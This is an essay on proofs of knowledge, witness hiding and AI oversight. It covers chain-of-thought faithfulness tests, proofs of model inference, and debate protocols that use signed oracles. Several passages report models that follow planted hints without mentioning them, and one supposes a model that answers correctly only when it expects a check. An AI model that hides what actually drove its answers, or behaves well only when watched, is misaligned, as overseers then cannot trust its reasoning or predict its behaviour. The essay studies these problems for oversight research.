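A proof of knowledge concerns the prover as well as the statement, but it shows only that the prover has a witness when the protocol runs. It doesn't show when the prover obtained the witness or whether its original answer depended on it. For example, a system that used the remainder test to decide that 15 is composite and then searched for a factor can prove that it knows one. A system that copied the factor from an answer sheet can also prove this.

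The witness came last in an earlier OpenAI release, from around the start of August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found arguments for ten open problems, and people used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. The model then wrote a Lean proof of each. These proofs are good evidence that the theorems are true, but they played no part in finding the original arguments.

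In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen and colleagues, who found that the Lean proof does not match the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does accurately reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the public has two witnesses for one theorem but cannot tell from them which one the models found first, or whether the models reached the result in some third way.

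### Whether stated reasoning matches the reasoning used

Many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Someone who wants to know how a model reached its answer could read this passage. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer, and they have developed several ways to test this.

One way to test whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer is to plant a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask the question again, adding a remark that suggests C. If the model now answers C, the hint caused the change, because nothing else in the question changed. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments of this kind by Turpin and colleagues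 in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025, which found that models frequently follow a hint without mentioning it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the chain of thought stays almost the same. The paper calls a chain of thought sufficient if it contains the information needed for the answer, and necessary if the model uses it to reach the answer. A model that goes straight from the question to the answer may still write a sufficient chain of thought as a justification. That chain of thought resembles a witness because it can support the answer without having produced it.

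To test whether a model's written reasoning is necessary for its answer, researchers change or remove that reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four methods: asking for an answer with no reasoning, inserting a mistake, rewording the reasoning, and replacing it with meaningless filler. For example, if a model has written that 17 × 6 is 102, researchers could change this to 112 and let it continue. An answer based on 112 would show that the model relies on the text, but one based on 102 could mean either that the model ignored the text or that it noticed the mistake.

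Another method, described in *Position* (2026), is to change the factors that a chain of thought presents as decisive and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. For example, if low income is the stated reason for rejecting a loan application, researchers can raise the income and leave everything else unchanged. If the model still rejects the application, income was probably not the deciding factor.

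Evidence is mixed on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that models often go on writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. It also cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. It cites evidence that larger models are less faithful, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* describes them as generally more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that found frequent unfaithfulness in natural settings as well as in tests with planted hints.

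A chain of thought is therefore useful but unreliable evidence of how a model reached its answer. No existing test can check that account as definitively as the Lean checker can check a proof.

### When a correct answer is enough

For some purposes, how an AI produced its answer does not matter. Someone who wants to use a theorem needs to know only that it is true, and its truth does not depend on how it was found. The system's reasoning may have been careless or even deceptive, but a sound checker will not accept a false theorem. Similarly, someone who wants to use a sorting program with a complete specification needs to know only that the program meets it. In these cases, a WI proof gives users all the information they need.

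People who oversee AI systems often need more than confirmation that an answer is correct, because they want to predict how a system will behave when nobody can check its answers. Suppose one model solves problems and another follows hints. On 100 questions with correct hints, both get every answer right, and both could obtain a valid witness for each answer afterwards. With misleading hints, the second model would get every answer wrong. An overseer could not tell the two models apart from the 100 witness-indistinguishable (WI) proofs. Nor could the overseer use them to tell a model that always tries to answer correctly from one that does so only when it expects a check.

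Credit also depends on how a result was reached. One of the ten results from August improves the known limits on how densely balls can be packed in high-dimensional space. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Stephen Miller accuses OpenAI of effectively plagiarising an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016. OpenAI replied that it meets the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. Experts could compare the two arguments only because OpenAI's proof was public. If OpenAI had given a WI proof of the theorem instead, it could have concealed which argument the model used.

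The published proof still does not show whether the model took the argument from the 2016 paper or arrived at it independently. There is a similar dispute over the Navier–Stokes solution. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic suggested the model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the October release has asked AI companies to provide information about the process, as well as formal proofs wherever possible.

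A witness does not show how a system reached its answer, but it can contain clues for anyone interested in the process. A witness-indistinguishable proof may remove those clues.

### Proofs of model inference

Some cryptographic proofs do concern how an answer was produced. In a proof of inference, a developer commits to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and later proves that the committed model produced a particular output from a particular input. Chiesa and colleagues cite zero-knowledge versions for models ranging from convolutional networks, often used for images, to large language models. They also cite proofs that a developer trained a model as claimed, and a system that certifies that a model's decisions are fair while protecting the model and its users' data.

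In these proofs, the witness consists of the weights, the random choices behind the commitments, and the trace, which lists every intermediate value in the computation. Because the trace records the process, the witness and the process are largely the same thing. But there may be only one valid witness, in which case witness indistinguishability guarantees nothing.

A toy model with two weights multiplies its input by the first and adds the second. With the weights 3 and 1, it turns the input 2 into 6 and then into 7. The weights 2 and 3 also turn 2 into 7, but through the intermediate value 4. If the developer claimed only that some weights turn 2 into 7, the claim would have several witnesses, but it would be true whatever weights this model had.

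The commitments tie the claim to the model. In the earlier scheme with the public key 9, a commitment to a weight w is (2^r, 9^r × 2^w) modulo 23 for a random r. With r = 4 for the weight 3 and r = 5 for the weight 1, the commitments are (16, 2) and (9, 16). Each commitment has only one opening, so the weights must be 3 and 1, and the trace must be 6 followed by 7. The developer could send all of these values to the user, and the protocol would still be WI.

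WH is not enough either. The developer could send the weights 3 and 1 and then give a zero-knowledge proof that the commitments contain them. In a large group, the user still could not compute the random numbers 4 and 5, which are also part of the witness, so the protocol could be WH even though it reveals the whole model. Zero knowledge rules this out because a simulator that has only the commitments could not produce the weights.

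Another option is a commitment scheme that hides its contents from every receiver. Suppose the developer commits to each weight w by sending 2^r × 3^w modulo 23, where r is a random number. With r = 2 for the weight 3 and r = 5 for the weight 1, the commitments are 16 and 4. The weights 2 and 3 give the same commitments with the random numbers 10 and 0. If weights are whole numbers from 0 to 10, four pairs of weights turn the input 2 into the answer 7, and each pair fits the commitments with exactly one choice of random numbers. This gives four witnesses, so a WI proof conceals which of the four models the developer has. But the existence of a witness no longer shows that the developer used the model it committed to. The protocol must also be a proof or argument of knowledge, and the developer must not know the logarithm of 3 to base 2, because with it the developer could switch to another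 model.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. If the statement specifies the random seed, the committed model has only one possible trace. If the statement is only that some seed leads to the answer, many seeds may do so, each with its own chain of thought. A WI proof would then hide which chain of thought the model wrote, which comes close to the original aim. But the developer can keep trying seeds until the model gives the answer the developer wants. An answer that the model gives once in 1,000 runs would take about 1,000 attempts. The developer and user can prevent this by choosing a public seed together, but that makes the trace unique again.

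A proof of inference also doesn't show that the answer is correct, because a model can run exactly as designed and still be wrong. A Lean proof establishes its theorem but doesn't show which model wrote it. A developer could combine the two by proving in zero knowledge that the committed model produced a file that the Lean checker accepts. This would confirm both the theorem and the source of its proof. It would not explain why the model chose that proof, and neither would the trace of the computation by itself, because the trace is a long list of numbers that someone would still have to interpret.

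## Hiding the witness when checking needs an outside judge

Witness indistinguishability (WI) and witness hiding (WH) assume a fast test for whether a witness is valid. For some claims about an AI system's output, the test depends on an outside source, such as a physician or a laboratory. In their October 2026 preprint, Chiesa and colleagues prove that no protocol can hide the witness for every such claim. They also show that a protocol can do so if the source signs its answers.

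### Computations that consult an oracle

In the first example, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and drafts an assessment of whether the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that the conclusion is justified, but the employee does not want to hand over the records. Whether the records support the conclusion depends on a physician's judgment.

In the second example, an AI system designs a drug molecule with certain claimed properties. A prospective partner wants evidence of those properties before committing, which requires a laboratory test. But the partner would need a sample to run the test, and analysing the sample could reveal the molecule's structure, which is a trade secret.

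Chiesa and colleagues treat the physician and the laboratory test as oracles. An oracle is a function f that both parties can query but whose inner workings neither can see. An oracle-aided computation D is a program that can query f while it runs. The claim is that some witness w makes D accept on input x, written D^f(x, w) = 1.

| | Fitness for work | Drug candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The employer or a licensing body | The prospective partner |
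| Statement x | The conclusion, with information identifying the records | The claimed properties, with information identifying the molecule |
| Witness w | The medical records | The molecule's structure |
| Oracle f | The physician | The laboratory test |
| Computation D | Asks the physician the questions needed to check the assessment | Runs the test and compares the results with the claim |

Blum's protocol cannot prove such a claim directly, because translating it into a claim about Hamiltonian cycles requires writing out every step of the test, and nobody can write out the steps of a physician's judgment. The prover could commit to the answers it says it received and prove that D accepts them, but the verifier would have no evidence that the answers were genuine.

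A protocol relativizes if it works with any oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a claim by the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute that results about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

Earlier research on these protocols aimed to reduce the verifier's work, so that it could confirm the result of a long computation by asking a human expert a few questions. In 2025, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that this is impossible for some oracle-aided computations. For example, suppose a claim is true only if 1,000 unrelated answers are all "yes". If one is "no", a verifier that checks 100 at random misses it 90% of the time.

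Chiesa and colleagues set this goal aside, because an employer might accept a slower check if it protects the records. They let the verifier run polynomially longer than the computation itself and ask only whether the witness can stay hidden.

### A table with a hidden row

The impossibility proof uses a random oracle, which is a function chosen uniformly at random and then fixed. Its answers form a table of independent random bits with 2^m rows and m columns. Each row is labeled with a different m-bit string, and querying the oracle with a row's label and a column number returns that entry. The statement is that some row contains only 0s, and a witness is the label of such a row.

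In the drug example, a label is a molecule's structure, each column is a test, and a 0 means the molecule passed. Asking for a result means submitting the structure.

Someone who has the right label can confirm it with m questions. Without the label, finding an all-zero row is very hard. When m = 100, the chance of finding one with a million questions is below 10^-24.

With m = 3, the table has eight rows, so the whole argument can be shown here. The middle column below shows a table with no all-zero row, so the statement is false. The last column shows the answers a cheating prover uses instead.

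| Row label | Real answers | Answers the cheating prover uses |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 101 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 110 | 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 |
| 111 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |

The cheating prover works as follows.

1. It picks a label at random, here 110.
2. It runs the honest prover's program with 110 as the witness.
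3. When the program asks about row 110, the cheating prover answers 0. It passes all other questions to the real oracle.
4. It sends the program's messages to the verifier, which still has access to the real oracle.

If the protocol is sound, the verifier almost always rejects, because the statement is false. In a run where row 110 does contain only 0s, the statement is true and the prover is honest, so a complete protocol makes the verifier accept.

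The prover's program receives the same answers in both runs, so it also behaves the same way towards the verifier. The oracle's answers to the verifier differ only in row 110, so the verifier has to ask about that row to reject in one run and accept in the other. Its question contains the label 110, which is the witness in the second run.

Anyone with the verifier's view can then recover the witness by rerunning the verifier's program, listing the rows it queries and testing each one. If m = 100 and the verifier makes 10,000 queries, this takes about a million oracle queries. This works even when the verifier is honest, because it has to query the right row to check the proof.

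### The size of the leak

This argument still has a gap, because completeness and witness hiding are guaranteed for a random table, but the second run uses a table with an overwritten row. Chiesa and colleagues close the gap by counting. With m = 3, a table with exactly one all-zero row can come from seven tables with no such row, because the overwritten row could have contained any of the seven other patterns. Every table with exactly one all-zero row has the same number of origins, so overwriting a random row produces each of them with equal probability. The overwritten table is therefore a random table with one witness.

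The probability that a random table has no all-zero row is (1 − 2^-m)^(2^m). For m = 3, this is (7/8)^8, or about 0.34. The probability is above 0.36 from m = 5 onwards and approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as m grows.

When the table has no all-zero row, at least one of three things must happen: the verifier accepts the cheating prover, it rejects the honest prover in the second run, or it asks about the witness's row. The soundness error bounds the first probability, the completeness error the second, and the witness-hiding error the third. Therefore

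completeness error + soundness error + witness-hiding error ≥ (1 − 2^-m)^(2^m) > 0.36.

If the first two errors are 0.01 each, the witness-hiding error exceeds 0.34. This figure understates the problem, because the definition counts a leak only when a witness exists, and the proof uses only tables with exactly one witness. About 37% of large random tables have exactly one, so a leak probability of about 0.35 over all tables means that the verifier learns the witness in at least 94% of runs on these tables.

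The theorem relies on no unproven assumption. The cheating prover takes only slightly longer than the honest one, so the theorem covers arguments as well as proofs. Zero knowledge implies witness hiding, so it is also impossible here.

Chiesa and colleagues state the theorem only for WH, and the following argument about WI is not in their paper. WI guarantees nothing on a table with only one all-zero row, but about 18% of large random tables have exactly two. If the prover holds the label of one of them, neither it nor the verifier has a realistic chance of finding the other, so the run proceeds almost exactly as if the other row were not all zero. The verifier asks about the prover's row at least 94% of the time and almost never asks about the other. Someone who knows both labels can tell from these questions which witness the prover used, so the protocol is not WI.

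In the two practical examples, the statement identifies the employee's records or the molecule, so it may have only one witness. In that case, WI would offer no protection.

### A debate between two AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check in full. Two systems argue for opposing claims, and a verifier decides between them. For example, one system could write out a long computation and the other could point to the first step it disputes, so the verifier need only check that step.

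*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the verifier consults human judgment a fixed number of times, however long the computation is. To check a legal contract, for example, the verifier would show a human rater only a small, fixed number of sentences. The paper also covers human judgments that vary at random from one occasion to the next.

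Debate therefore avoids the limit on efficient checking, but it requires one of the two systems to be honest. Chen and colleagues point out that the systems must also be equally capable and have the right incentives. In addition, a dishonest debater may construct an argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

A second AI system does not solve the privacy problem. Chiesa and colleagues consider two ways to assign the secret.

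- **Both systems receive the witness.** Either of them may be dishonest, and a dishonest system can send the witness straight to the verifier.
- **Only the system defending the claim receives it.** The witness must then stay hidden from the opponent and the verifier together, since they may cooperate.

For the second arrangement, Chiesa and colleagues require only that an opponent and a verifier who both follow the rules cannot compute a witness from everything they have seen between them. Even this weak requirement is impossible to meet in general. Combining the opponent and the verifier into a single program that runs both and outputs the verifier's decision turns the debate into an ordinary protocol between one prover and one verifier. This protocol has the same completeness, soundness and witness hiding, so the earlier theorem rules it out.

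In the table example, the opponent can help only by querying the oracle or advising the verifier. The opponent doesn't have the label, so it is no more able than the verifier to check the right row without learning which one it is.

The combined program must be efficient, so the result covers only debates in which the honest opponent is efficient. An opponent with unlimited time could read the whole table and find any all-zero row without the prover's help.

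In Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's version of debate for claims with witnesses, the prover announces the witness at the start. This is reasonable if the witness is a solution the verifier wants, but it rules out privacy.

### Signed answers

In the impossibility proof, the verifier can confirm that an answer is genuine only by asking the oracle the same question. Chiesa and colleagues remove this obstacle by having the oracle return, for each question q, an answer a and a digital signature on the pair (q, a). Anyone with the public verification key can check the signature without asking the question again.

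The prover could send the verifier its whole record of questions, answers and signatures. The verifier would be convinced, but the questions might contain the medical records or the molecule's structure. Instead, the prover keeps the record secret and gives a zero-knowledge argument that it knows a witness w and a record for which

- D accepts w when it receives the answers in the record, and
- every question and answer in the record has a valid signature.

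Checking these two conditions is an ordinary computation with no oracle queries, so standard protocols apply again, including parallel copies of Blum's protocol if WI is enough.

The table shows why this works. An honest prover asks for the m entries in its row and receives m signed 0s. The cheating prover in the impossibility proof can still give its copy of the honest program 0s for every entry in row 110, but it can't supply the signatures without forging the oracle's signature.

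Chiesa and colleagues use an argument of knowledge because valid signatures on false answers exist, even though no efficient forger can find them. If a prover convinces the verifier of a false claim, the knowledge extractor recovers a record containing at least one forged signature on a false answer.

Their construction works for every oracle-aided computation, as long as there are hash functions for which no efficient algorithm can find two inputs with the same output, even with access to the signed oracle. The honest verifier queries the oracle only for its verification key, and the verifier's running time grows with the logarithm of the computation's length. A cheating prover can succeed in one run with probability up to about 3/4, so the parties repeat the protocol in sequence. Repeating it 128 times lowers this bound to about 10^-16.

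The method also makes checking efficient without an honest opponent. Chiesa and Tromer used signed oracles for this in 2010, and the new construction adds zero knowledge.

Signed answers also make WI useful when there are several witnesses. Suppose an AI system has designed two molecules with the claimed properties, and a laboratory has signed results for both. If the statement does not identify either molecule, a WI argument of knowledge would conceal which one the system used in its proof. This follows from the definition of WI, although Chiesa and colleagues do not discuss it.

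### Trusting the signer

This solution shifts trust to the signer, who sees every question. The physician still reads the medical records and the laboratory still learns the molecule's structure. If either passes this information to the verifier, the protocol provides no privacy.

The verifier also has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to protect the signing key. A company that bribed the laboratory or stole its key could get false results signed and prove that a useless molecule works. The protocol would hide the results from the partner, who could not check them for signs of fraud.

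A signature shows who gave an answer, not whether the answer is correct. If a physician makes a mistake, the protocol will still confirm a conclusion based on it. Physical tests add another problem, because a laboratory tests a sample, while the computation refers to a structure. Before signing, the laboratory would have to confirm that the sample has the structure the prover claims.

If the oracle is a database or another AI model, the signer could be trusted hardware that runs the oracle and signs its output. But someone might tamper with the hardware or replace it with a counterfeit. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for monitoring AI computing that records evidence mainly by tapping network connections and evaluates it separately on isolated machines. The design does not rely on hardware signing keys as its only defence against tampering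 and counterfeits.

Whether it is reasonable to add a signer depends on who already has the information. The physician in the first example must see the records to judge them, so asking for a signature reveals nothing new. But a company that tests its molecules in its own laboratory would have to send them to an outside laboratory, because the partner has no reason to trust results that the company signed itself.

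### Judges that are not random

The theorem rules out a protocol that works for every oracle and every computation, but privacy may still be possible for a particular physician or laboratory. Chiesa and colleagues note that their proof treats test results as independent random bits. In a random table, the other rows give no information about the witness's row. But related molecules often behave similarly, so published results about them could provide some evidence about a secret molecule without revealing it.

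Privacy is also possible if there are few enough questions for the verifier to ask them all. Suppose a physician's judgment depends only on an employee's age group, blood pressure range, and whether they have had seizures, with ten possible age groups and ten blood pressure ranges. The employer could ask the physician about all 200 combinations. The AI system could then prove in zero knowledge that the employee's committed records match a combination the physician approved. The employer's questions would be the same for every employee, so they would reveal nothing about this one. This approach is infeasible with 2^100 possible questions.

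Other kinds of structure make checking more efficient but do not necessarily hide the witness. Chen and colleagues study robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. They consider this a natural requirement when the oracle is human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer is not very meaningful. A designer can sometimes make a computation robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

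In one protocol, the prover commits to all the questions and answers and shows that the computation accepts with them. The prover then opens a random selection, and the verifier asks the oracle the same questions. Suppose a computation relies on answers to 10,000 questions about the passages of a contract and tolerates errors in 1% of them. If more than 1% are wrong, the chance that 460 random checks find no errors is less than 1%.

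The verifier sees the 460 questions it checks, so the protocol is not zero knowledge if the contract is secret. It might still be witness hiding, because the verifier may be unable to reconstruct the other passages. But if every question contains a molecule's complete structure, a single check reveals the whole witness. The impossibility proof uses a computation that is not robust, because changing one answer in the witness's row changes its result. The theorem thus leaves open which robust computations allow witness hiding.

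Chen and colleagues also consider oracles whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Suppose the oracle answers each question z with z² modulo 11, and the prover has asked about 3 and 5.

1. The prover commits to the line G(u) = 2u + 1, which has the value 3 at position 1 and 5 at position 2. It also commits to F(u) = (2u + 1)², which gives the answers 9 and 3 at the same positions. It proves that the computation accepts with these questions and answers.
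2. The verifier picks a random position, say 4. The prover opens G(4) = 9 and F(4) = 81, which is 4 modulo 11.
3. The verifier asks the oracle about 9 and confirms that the answer is 4.

If the prover had committed to a false F of degree at most 2, that F could match the correct one in at most two of the 11 positions. With a much larger modulus, one question to the oracle would almost always catch a false F.

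The value G(4) = 9 narrows the secret questions to 11 of the 121 possible pairs. If the prover had asked just one question, G would be constant, and opening it anywhere would reveal that question. To prevent such leaks, the prover could add a random dummy question at position 3 and use the curve through all three points. The opened value at position 4 would then be uniformly random and reveal nothing about the other two questions. Chen and colleagues consider only correctness and efficiency, but the dummy question suggests that low-degree oracles could also allow privacy if the rest of the protocol were zero knowledge. Any fixed database can be encoded as a low-degree polynomial, but no such encoding is known for a physician's judgment.

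Other researchers have had little time to examine the preprint. Chiesa and colleagues say they wrote the impossibility proof themselves and used AI tools to produce first drafts of the proofs for debate and signed oracles, which they then revised and checked.
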